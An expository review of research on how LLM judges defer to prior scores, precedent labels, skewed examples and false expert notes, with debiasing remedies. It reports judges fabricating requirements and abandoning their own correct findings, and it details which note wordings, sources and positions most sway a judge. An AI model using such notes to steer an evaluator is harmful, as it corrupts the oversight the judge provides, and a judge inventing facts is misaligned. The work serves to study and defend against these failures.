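Some companies have a model revise a text until an LLM judge accepts it, and each new prompt may include the score from the previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the next one. They used 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The judge scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more meant acceptance. There were three versions of the prompt:

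- **No note.** The judge sees the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- **Revision note.** The prompt adds that the text is a revision.
- **Full note.** The prompt adds the number of the attempt, from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

Eight models assessed every text 100 times with each version at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 calls. The table compares the full note with no note.

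| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
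| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Scores fell reliably in seven models, though the fall was tiny in two of them. Llama-3.1-8B's scores barely changed, and its rise in acceptance is too uncertain to mean much. The effect on Claude varied a lot between texts, as its wide interval shows. Averaged over the models, code reviews lost only 0.05 points, while the other kinds of text lost about 0.3. Scores still fell by 0.23 when Kapetanovic and colleagues looked only at combinations of model and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 without the note, so texts that already scored close to 5 and had little room to rise can explain at most part of the fall.

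Nothing in the judges' prompt indicated that the prior scores were random. In a real revision system, a text on its fourth attempt has already failed three times, which a sensible judge might take as a sign of a weak writer. Some reduction in score could therefore be reasonable, but the right amount is unknown because it depends on how much a typical revision improves a text.

### A fixed penalty or a pull towards the number

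When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The mean score was 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full note. This suggests that the judge wasn't averaging its own score with the earlier one, because a prior score of 1.0 would then have lowered the result much more than a 3.9. The model's most likely first digit also changed from "5", with a probability of 93% without a note, to "4", with almost 100% with the full note, whatever the prior score.

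The researchers call this response threshold-like, meaning the note triggers a roughly fixed drop as soon as it appears. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted to the note.

GPT-4.1 showed this fixed penalty on one text but ordinary anchoring on another, a summary that the researchers used to test remedies. On that summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, so w was about 0.27. A straight line with that slope gives a score of about 3.4 after a prior of 1.0 and 4.2 after a prior of 3.9. The 4.2 is almost exactly what the model gave with no note.

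The design also can't show how much of the drop in the main experiment came from the prior score itself. The full note includes the attempt number and has a different layout from the revision note, and either difference could make a judge stricter. On the piece of creative writing, the word "revision" alone accounted for 0.20 of the 0.64 points lost. A cleaner comparison would keep the same layout and replace the prior score with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number of 2.7. It would also help to test prior scores above 4. If a prior of 4.8 raised the scores, the judge would be anchoring on the number, but if it lowered them, any mention of an earlier assessment would be making the judge harsher.

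### A reasoning prompt and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt on that same summary. One required the model to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence from the text, before scoring. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Prompt | Score with no note | Score with full note | Change | Rise per point of prior score |
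|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Reasoning made the anchoring worse by both measures. The warning stopped the model from responding to the size of the prior score, but the note still lowered the text's score by almost half a point. By the researchers' main measure, the change from no note to full note, the warning failed. But the warning also raised the score when there was no note, so the warned and unwarned judges started from different baselines. Measured against the ordinary prompt's score of 4.25 without a note, the warned judge with the note was off by 0.21 points and the unwarned judge by 0.43. Nobody knows the correct score for this text, so it is unclear whether the warning helped.

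The researchers then used industry data with correct answers. A company's automatic classifier had sorted 441 marketing messages into three compliance categories, and people had labelled them as well. The classifier was wrong on 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it saw no note, but only 25 (48% fewer) when the full note included the classifier's wrong label. The revision note alone, without the label, had no such effect (51 corrections), so the label is the most likely cause.

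The researchers invented a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these messages correctly without a note, but switched to the invented label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%) when given the note. The totals below combine both groups.

| Prompt | Correct with no note, out of 441 | Correct with a wrong label in the note | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 215 | 175 | 40 |
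| Reasoning | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

The warning clearly helped here, while the reasoning prompt raised accuracy but did not make the judge less sensitive to the label. The warning may work better on categories because a judge can ignore a label completely, whereas a score can still shift by a few tenths. One data set and one text are not enough to tell.

On its own, GPT-4.1 got 215 messages right, slightly fewer than the 219 that the classifier it was checking got right, so a sound judge would have given the classifier's label real weight. The experiment could measure only harmful flips because every label it used was wrong. With the classifier's real labels, half the notes would have been correct and some of the flips would have been helpful.

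### Recorded decisions on similar cases

A system that decides refunds or insurance claims may look up similar past cases and put them in the prompt. Each past case contains facts and a recorded decision, and the two have opposite effects on the model's decision. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies. All were close calls, meaning that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved each request on some tries and denied it on others.

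In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days if the game was played for under two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion. The researchers wrote six near-copies of each request to use as past cases. Three had facts supporting approval, such as 40 minutes of play, and three had facts supporting denial, such as 120 hours. They showed DeepSeek one set of three at a time, with all three marked as approved, all three marked as denied, or no decisions shown. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests.

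| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised approval by 41.7 points on average. Changing the facts from deniable to approvable, with no decisions shown, lowered it by 26.2 points. The changes for GPT-5.6 Luna were similar, at 32.7 and −21.0 points. In an ordinary database the decisions would mostly match the facts, so the two effects would partly cancel. Approvable cases marked as approved led to 44.1% approval, and deniable cases marked as denied led to 28.7%. A test that only changed the facts and decisions together would show this 15-point difference but not the two larger effects.

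Following the recorded decisions is partly defensible. The policy leaves a refund after 120 hours of play to discretion, so if the company gave one, a customer with three hours seems to have a stronger claim. But in another near-copy, the customer asked for a refund on a type of in-game currency that the policy excludes. If that case is marked as approved, someone probably recorded the decision wrongly, so it doesn't show how the company uses its discretion.

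The effect of the facts is harder to justify. Three hours of play looks like too much next to three customers who played for under two, although the request and the policy are the same. Yao and colleagues considered whether the comparison might alert the model to real weaknesses in a request. If so, approvable past cases should mainly hurt requests that deserve denial. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone, and the effect was about the same for requests they would approve (−24.6 points) as for those they would deny (−23.3).

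The effect of the recorded decisions depends heavily on how similar the past cases are to the current request. It fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, while the effect of the facts was still −22.3 points. On requests that weren't close calls, past decisions on near-copies of a different request moved approval by only 4 points.

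The researchers also tried having a model decide each past case afresh from its facts before showing it, so that errors in the records would not spread. When they reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing the cases most likely to come up, using the records directly shifted new decisions by 40 points toward the errors. Re-checking reduced the shift to between 5 and 10 points. This apparently large improvement comes from an unplanned analysis. The planned measure, which also counted the checking model's own mistakes, improved by 31% to 50%, short of the 70% target.

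### Skewed examples in the prompt

A prompt can also include other cases as few-shot examples, worked examples that show the judge how to do its task. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B four such examples and asked it to accept or reject another model's answers to questions about videos. They changed the examples but kept the answers fixed. Two human annotators supplied the reference verdicts for 200 answers from each of two data sets, and another model settled their disagreements.

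| Accepted examples, out of four | Judge's acceptance, first data set (reference 56.5%) | Judge's acceptance, second data set (reference 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Using three accepted examples out of four raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the reference on the first data set and 19.5 points above it on the second. Using three rejected examples did not lower the rate. With mostly accepted examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on the first data set and wrongly rejected seven. These counts give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.84, within the range of 0.43 to 0.93 for the other sets of examples, while the threshold (c) moved from about −0.1 to −1.1. The skewed examples therefore shifted the judge's threshold, with little sign that it became worse at telling good answers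 from bad ones.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards accepting answers, so accepted examples increase the bias while rejected ones only cancel it. Their data don't show such a bias. With balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did, and its errors were split almost evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. They also tested only one set of examples skewed each way, and the set with three acceptances had a different mix of question types. They argue that this mix could not produce such a large jump, but they did not test a matched set.

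The refund experiment gives another reason not to generalise, because negative decisions had the stronger effect there. Past cases marked "denied" lowered approval by 28 and 31 points, depending on the facts, compared with past cases that showed no decision. Cases marked "approved" raised it by only 11 and 14. The two experiments differ in their models, in how closely the examples resemble the case, and in whether the decisions are unanimous, and any of these could explain the reversal. Balancing the examples is still an easy precaution, especially since people tend to illustrate a task with good answers.

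## Treating an unverified label as a fact

The recorded decisions in the refund experiment were about other customers, but the note on the expense file, "flagged as fraudulent by a previous reviewer", is about the case the judge has to decide. It is an unverified label because it gives an answer that nobody has checked. It shows only that a reviewer once suspected the contractor, and the judge makes an error by treating it as proof that the contractor committed fraud.

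A judge can report the label by writing that a previous reviewer flagged the file, which is true whatever the contractor did. It can also give the label some weight, and Bayes' rule determines how much. Or it can use the label as a premise, for example by writing that the client's letter must be a forgery because the claims are fraudulent.

A judge that treats the label as a fact can misjudge the rest of the file. Suppose the client's letter is forged in 60% of the fraudulent files that contain one, and never in honest files. In the earlier example with strong receipts, the chance of fraud was 4% even after counting the reviewer's note, so the chance that the letter is forged is 0.04 × 0.60, or 2.4%. A judge that assumes fraud puts that chance at 60%. It may then cite the letter as further evidence of fraud, although it suspects the letter only because of the label.

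### A false expert note and four agentic judges

Brown and colleagues, whose flip counts appeared earlier, ran the most thorough experiment on this error. Their judges assessed the work of AI agents on five sets of tasks. They had the full record of each agent's actions, and could run code, query databases and open files. Each judge assessed every item three times without the contradicting expert's note, then three times with the note in its instructions. The majority verdict from each set of three counted. Automatic tests supplied the correct answers.

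The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File organisation | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command-line jobs | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Average of the five | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

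Brown and colleagues summarise this as up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned, which matches the average for Opus. The highest single figure is 77%, but it is based on only 47 items. Sonnet's low figures on the last two sets may understate how often it overturns correct verdicts, because it was judging its own work there and models tend to favour their own output.

High accuracy without a note did not make a judge resistant to one. Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without a note, but it would become the least accurate if somebody placed the note only on items that a judge would otherwise get right. Its accuracy would fall from 76.3% to 47.0%, while Sonnet's would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%.

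### Wording, source and position

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet work that had failed and a list of seven or nine types of error. Sonnet marked each type as present or absent, with and without a note listing all of them. They measured the share of types marked absent without the note that Sonnet marked present with it. For example, if Sonnet marked two of twelve types as present without the note and eight with it, it added six of the remaining ten, or 60%.

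| Feature | Version | Share of remaining error types added |
|---|---|---|
| Form | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat the work as pre-screened and containing the errors | 46% |
| | Tells the judge to check for the errors | 24% |
| | Mentions that somebody flagged errors that need checking | 22% |
| Stated source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | Nobody named | 62% |
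| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier LLM judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Position | In the judge's instructions | 77% |
| | In a user's message at the end | 66% |
| | In an assistant's message at the end of the agent's record | 43% |

Flat assertions had far more effect than requests to check, and claims attributed to an expert had more effect than claims attributed to a machine. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than filler text of the same length. These percentages come from a single model, Sonnet, and measure how much its judgements changed. They don't measure how often it was wrong, because nobody knew for certain which types of error each piece of work contained.

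A much weaker note, which claimed no authority, still seemed to affect the pass-or-fail verdicts. It began "I only skimmed this quickly" and suggested that the agent might not have finished. With this note, an average of 11% of correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 31% with the confident expert's note. Some of the 11% is probably chance, since verdicts on doubtful items vary between runs. Chance should affect both figures about equally, so the 20-point difference between them is better evidence than either figure alone.

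False notes of failure did more harm than false notes of success on four of the five sets.

| Tasks | Correct passes turned into fails | Correct fails turned into passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File organisation | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line jobs | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues suspect that the software fixes differ partly because the agent had usually left behind passing tests, which are hard to dispute. On the other tasks, a judge looking for a reason to fail the work can nearly always find a debatable detail.

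### Over-trust, fabrication and under-investigation

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note, and vote on what had gone wrong.

In over-trust, the judge checks the work properly, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it counted the 200 new rows, checked their contents and found that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the work as failed.

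Fabrication means inventing a fact or a requirement to support the note. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the right folders, then suggested that the official test probably checked a different folder, although nothing in the task supported this. The judge had taken the expert's verdict as a premise and worked out what would have to be true for the expert to be right.

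In under-investigation, the judge stops checking too early. One agent should have analysed a database with about 240,000 current salaries, but it made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that instead. When the judge had no note, it counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When it was given a false note that the agent had succeeded, it saw the real tables in a list but never queried them, and rated the work 95% complete.

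Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of those by Claude Opus. (Brown and colleagues give the Opus version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) The two open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, had a more even mix. Three people also labelled 97 harmful flips on the pass-or-fail question without seeing the models' votes. They attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to fabrication, so over-trust does seem to be the main cause. (The paper's counts for this check don't quite agree, since 73% of 97 is 71 and another passage implies 59.)

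The human labels also cast doubt on the claim that judges fabricate most when the answer is easy to check. The models labelled 26 of those 97 cases as fabrication, and the people labelled about nine. The apparent peak on these questions may therefore come from the models' labelling.

The two Claude judges also flipped more often in runs where they took more steps, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23, while the correlation for the open-weight judges was negative. The positive correlations suggest that too little investigation is a poor explanation of the Claude judges' errors. They don't show that investigating made those judges worse, because difficult items need more steps and are easier to get wrong, and a judge whose findings contradict the expert may keep checking before it accepts the expert's label.

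### Four remedies

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The guard instruction is the one-line warning discussed earlier, telling the judge not to defer to previous reviews. Citing evidence requires the judge to list the task's requirements and name an observed fact for each. The learned skill is a page of advice the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs, such as to rerun tests and ignore claims that an expert has already reviewed the work. The second review is another call, without tools, that overturns a verdict of failure if the verdict cites no specific observed fault.

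The last column applies the rates to the same 2,000 hypothetical files as before. The judge gets 1,500 of them right on its own, and every note contradicts the judge's original answer.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −120 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | −15 |
| Cite evidence | 16% | 19% | −145 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −55 |
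| Second review | 16% | 29% | −95 |

Requiring evidence barely reduced the harmful flips and removed over a third of the helpful ones, so the judge would do slightly worse than with no remedy. That makes sense if over-trust is the main problem, because the judge already has the evidence and overrides it. The second review preserved the helpful flips, but it cannot correct errors caused by a false note of success because it looks only at failures.

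The guard instruction and the learned skill did best, but whoever wrote them knew what kind of note the judge would face. The starting rate of 18% is also higher than Sonnet's 11% in the main experiment (78 of 731 correct verdicts). The two sets of results evidently use different items or averaging methods, so the comparison between remedies is more reliable than the exact rates.

### Labels from patients, players and code analysers

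Other researchers have studied labels in different settings. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) presented models with patients who had misdiagnosed themselves. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used accusations from the party game Werewolf. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) added notes from a program that analyses code, and Shahriar and colleagues marked code with the verdict of an earlier scan.

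| Study | Label | How often it was right | Direction that moved verdicts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | An expert's verdict on an agent's work | About a quarter of the time | Failure, on four of five sets |
| Zuo and colleagues | A patient's own diagnosis | Never | Not comparable, as every label was wrong |
| Yang and colleagues | One player's claim that another is a wolf | Sometimes, as honest players and wolves both made accusations | Not comparable, as every label was an accusation |
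| Liu and Gao | A note that a safety check is present or missing | Never in the false-note tests | Assurances that code is safe |
| Shahriar and colleagues | "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" from an earlier scan | Half the time | Differed between models |

### A patient's wrong diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and had GPT-4o-mini play two versions of the patient. The ordinary patient described the case fully. The biased patient believed the most misleading wrong option, stressed the symptoms that fitted it, and mentioned the rest but played them down. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose an answer. All six models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

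The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, the patient is also biased.

| Model | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Prompt to consider all medical aspects | o1-mini makes the final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
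| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 72.8 |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points, with the smallest drops in the strongest models. Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they chose the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief, and it would have attracted more than a third of the errors anyway. The biased condition also changed both the stated diagnosis and the emphasis on particular symptoms, so the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to the label alone.

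The prompt to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A prompt to look out for the patient's bias had effects ranging from −2.5 to +7.8 points. The effects of a prompt to separate objective facts from subjective claims ranged from −7.0 to +2.5 points.

Passing the finished conversation to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, raised accuracy far more. o1-mini also raised accuracy with ordinary patients, to between 78% and 85%, so much of the gain came from using a better diagnostician. The biased patient lowered o1-mini's accuracy by only 2.1 points when o1-mini conducted the whole consultation itself, compared with 5.5 to 14.8 points when it read a conversation that another model had conducted. The other model's questions and replies had probably incorporated the patient's belief, so it no longer looked like one person's opinion in the record.

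### Accusations in Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion. Yang and colleagues had language models play 200 seven-player games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then tested 40 configurations of open-weight models as onlookers on the village side. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), read the message, and reported how much its belief had changed.

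A villager's direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 on average, and a tentative one raised it by 0.49. When the accuser was actually a wolf, the increases were 0.74 and 0.30. Direct accusations therefore had a larger effect here too, but a shift of about one point on this scale looks more like weighing an accusation than accepting it as fact.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that models believed accusers they trusted about as much when the accuser was a wolf (0.96) as when the accuser was a villager (0.94). This is weaker evidence of an error than it seems, because the model can't see who is a wolf. If it trusts two players equally, it should normally take their accusations equally seriously, so its mistake was to trust the wolf in the first place.

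Accusations from distrusted players are more revealing, because wolves know who their partners are and have little reason to expose them. An accusation by a likely wolf should therefore, if anything, make the accused look more innocent. Models with up to four billion parameters still became more suspicious of the accused, by 0.30 points. Models with 30 billion or more became slightly less suspicious of the accused, by 0.12 points, and more suspicious of the accuser. The smaller models seem to have responded to the accusation and paid too little attention to who made it.

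### Assurances and alarms about code

Liu and Gao used labels that were specific enough to check against the code. They showed models C and C++ functions, some with a security flaw and some with the flaw repaired, together with notes from an analyser. On flawed functions, they replaced true warnings with false assurances. For example, a note might cite line 12 as checking an index when that line contains only "return -1;". On repaired functions, they added false alarms that a check was missing.

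DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of flaws with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances. False alarms, contrary to their wording, raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. On average across seven other models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

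DeepSeek's model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers, but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This suggests that the false assurances did damage partly because the model usually didn't check them, although it could refute most of them when asked to. Part of the damage may have a simpler cause, though. Each false assurance replaced a true warning, and losing that warning could also have made the flaw harder to find.

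Rewording assurances as claims "to verify" raised detection from 64% to 82% on the original functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A separate call that checked every claim and listed the refuted ones for the judge worked better. In a test planned in advance on unseen functions, it raised detection from 54% to 66% for DeepSeek's model and from 78% to 84% for Qwen-plus, although the gain for Qwen-plus could also be chance.

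These results seem to contradict those of Brown and colleagues, whose judges were more easily led to rate good work as bad. The difference may come from how specific the label is. A model can disprove a claim that a check is missing by finding the check, but it can't easily disprove a vague claim that some requirements remain unmet.

Shahriar and colleagues used equally vague marks, and the direction of their effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for flawed C and C++ functions was 28 percentage points higher when an earlier scan had marked them "VULNERABLE" than when it had marked them "SAFE", and its false alarm rate on sound functions was 32 points higher. A "VULNERABLE" mark lowered GPT 5.2's detection rate by 9 points, while a "SAFE" mark made almost no difference. Mistral Small 3 went against explicit marks but followed softer wording about whether the code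 had passed its checks.

### Three explanations of deference

One possible explanation is that models learn to defer to any confident view in a prompt, because the people who rate answers during training may reward agreement. None of these experiments varied the training, so their evidence is indirect. Laubrock's comparison comes closest. Most of the models in it gave a stated percentage far too much weight only after assistant training, but the percentage was a statistic, not somebody's opinion. The over-trust in the database example looks like deference, since the judge had no doubt about what it had found. But a general habit of agreeing can't explain why GPT 5.2 moved against an explicit label, or why DeepSeek's model disputed most of the false alarms.

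Trusting a stated expert may instead be reasonable, and the effects of source and certainty support this. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same ranking when judges choose between two answers, with judges favouring answers attributed to experts, then to people, then to language models, then to unknown sources. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" changed how often judges chose an answer by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human" and "unknown". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that answers from human experts influenced models more than answers from other models did, in experiments that separated a source's authority from its accuracy.

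The best evidence for this explanation comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026). The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw summaries of both documents and, in some versions of the task, a line from an amendment record. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

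| What the judge saw besides the summaries | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| "In force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Three of the judges largely stopped following the record once they had a reason to doubt it, as a judge that takes reliability into account should. But they seem to have ignored it from then on, even where it was right. For 48 standards that were still in force, GPT-5.5 raised no false alarms when it trusted the record, but ten when the same line was called an unverified note. "No replacement recorded" accurately describes the record, but the judges mostly treated it as showing that no replacement existed.

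Reasonable trust also doesn't explain the worst cases in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. A judge that has just counted the 200 rows has little reason to rely on an expert's opinion. Sonnet still added 62% of the remaining error types when the accusation had no named source, only 18 percentage points less than when it came from an expert. Liu and Gao's models had equal reason to trust all of the analyser's notes, since the prompt described its analysis as exact, but they accepted notes that reported no problem more readily than notes that reported one.

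A third possibility is that the judge treats the note as an instruction. Models learn to follow what their operator writes at the top of the prompt, and a note there may look like part of the task. This fits the effect of position well, but it doesn't explain why telling the judge to treat the work as faulty influenced it less than stating that the work was faulty. Perhaps models accept the note as background rather than as a command, as someone sitting an exam accepts the facts stated in the question. That would explain why an unsigned assertion works so well, and why a judge might invent a second test folder to make the expert right.

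Position and trust are hard to separate in the existing data, because a line in the agent's own record looks less like an expert's opinion. A better test would put the same signed review either in the judge's instructions or in a file that it opens with its tools, and state how often the reviewer had been right before. If trust is the cause, a reviewer with a record no better than chance should have no influence in either place. If the judge treats whatever is in its instructions as fact, that reviewer should still change verdicts when the review is in the instructions, but have little effect when it is in the file. Running both versions on a model before and after assistant training would show whether the model learns this habit during that training.

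## Asking for mitigating factors and the opposite case

A language model judging a contractor's receipts may treat the label "flagged as fraudulent" as settled and never assess how the receipts would look if the contractor were honest. The obvious remedy is to prompt it to do so. Psychologists have tried this on people for over forty years, usually under the name "consider the opposite".

### The method in people

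In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

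The closest human parallel to the expense file is an experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth, described in the blog post *The Butler Did It, of Course!* Participants read a police file and named a suspect halfway through. Nearly all named the obvious one, and they tended to stay with that person even after a stronger suspect emerged. In a follow-up, asking participants to say why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias. Similarly, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against an anchor weakened its effect, even among experts.

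The reason the method works is less obvious. People who explain how an event might come about tend to judge it more likely afterwards, even though they know it is hypothetical. Explaining the opposite outcome might cancel this effect only because people then choose a judgement halfway between the two outcomes, or because they get confused and choose the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested these possibilities with events that could turn out in more than two ways. Explaining any plausible alternative reduced the bias, whether or not it was the opposite outcome. The size of the reduction depended on how plausible the alternative seemed. Participants also went on to consider further outcomes that nobody had mentioned.

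These studies also suggest two ways the method can go wrong. If explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, asking for an explanation of the contractor's innocence could bias a judge that had no suspicion to begin with. Asking for more reasons can also backfire. In *When debiasing backfires*, participants listed either two or ten ways a past event might have turned out differently. Those who listed ten found it hard, and their hindsight bias (the feeling that the outcome had been predictable all along) grew. The researchers think these participants took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives.

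### Protective factors in risk assessment

Clinicians who assess whether a patient is likely to become violent use a related method. *The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for Violence Risk (SAPROF)* (de Vries Robbé, Veldhuizen and de Vogel, 2020) describes a checklist made up entirely of protective factors, which make violence less likely. Assessors use it alongside a checklist of risk factors so that they consider the patient's strengths systematically. It has 17 items, including empathy and financial management. Assessors can record that a patient has none of these strengths, because they score each item as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some extent) or 2 (clearly present) (*Characteristics of People Returned to Prison From Medium Secure Psychiatric Services*).

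In a meta-analysis under the same main title, Burghart, de Ruiter and colleagues found that the scores predict the absence of violence both in institutions and after discharge. *Dynamic Protective Factors Relevant to Sexual Offending* gives the effect for violence in institutions as 0.88 standard deviations, which is large. It is less clear whether protective factors improve predictions when an assessor already has the risk factors. Palo Alto University's *A Longstanding Clinical Oversight?* describes a study of 75 inpatients that did not find such an improvement, although a study that small could easily miss a modest one.

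### Four requests for the expense file

Prompts that ask for "the other side" can ask for quite different things.

| Request | Wording for the expense file | A typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| List mitigating facts | "List every fact in the file that counts against fraud, and say where it appears. If there are none, write 'none'." | The client's letter confirms two dinners that evening. |
| Explain the facts innocently | "For each suspicious item, say how it could have arisen if the contractor is honest, and how often that happens." | People often lose taxi receipts. |
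| Argue the other side | "You are the contractor's lawyer. Make the strongest case that the claims are honest." | A one-sided speech |
| Say why the verdict could be wrong | "You have called this file fraudulent. Why might that be wrong?" | The verdict relies on a note that gives no reasons. |

The first request is the easiest to check, because each fact is either in the file or not. The word "mitigating" is risky, though, because lawyers use it for circumstances that make an offence less serious, such as repaying the money. A judge asked for mitigating factors might therefore assume that there was an offence, much as some of the simulated jurors Wu tested took regret as an admission. Asking for "facts that count against fraud" avoids the problem.

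Asking for innocent explanations prompts the judge to consider the part of the likelihood ratio that people tend to neglect, which is how probable the evidence would be if the suspicion were false. This helps only if the judge also estimates how common each explanation is.

A lawyer's speech needs more caution because a competent lawyer can write one for a guilty client as well as for an innocent one. The speech's existence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence of honesty, so only the facts it points out should count.

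Of the four requests, only asking why the verdict could be wrong can favour either side, depending on the verdict. If the judge had passed the file, the same question would produce reasons for suspicion. The other three always favour the contractor, so they suit a judge known to accuse too readily.

### A lawyer who challenges each finding

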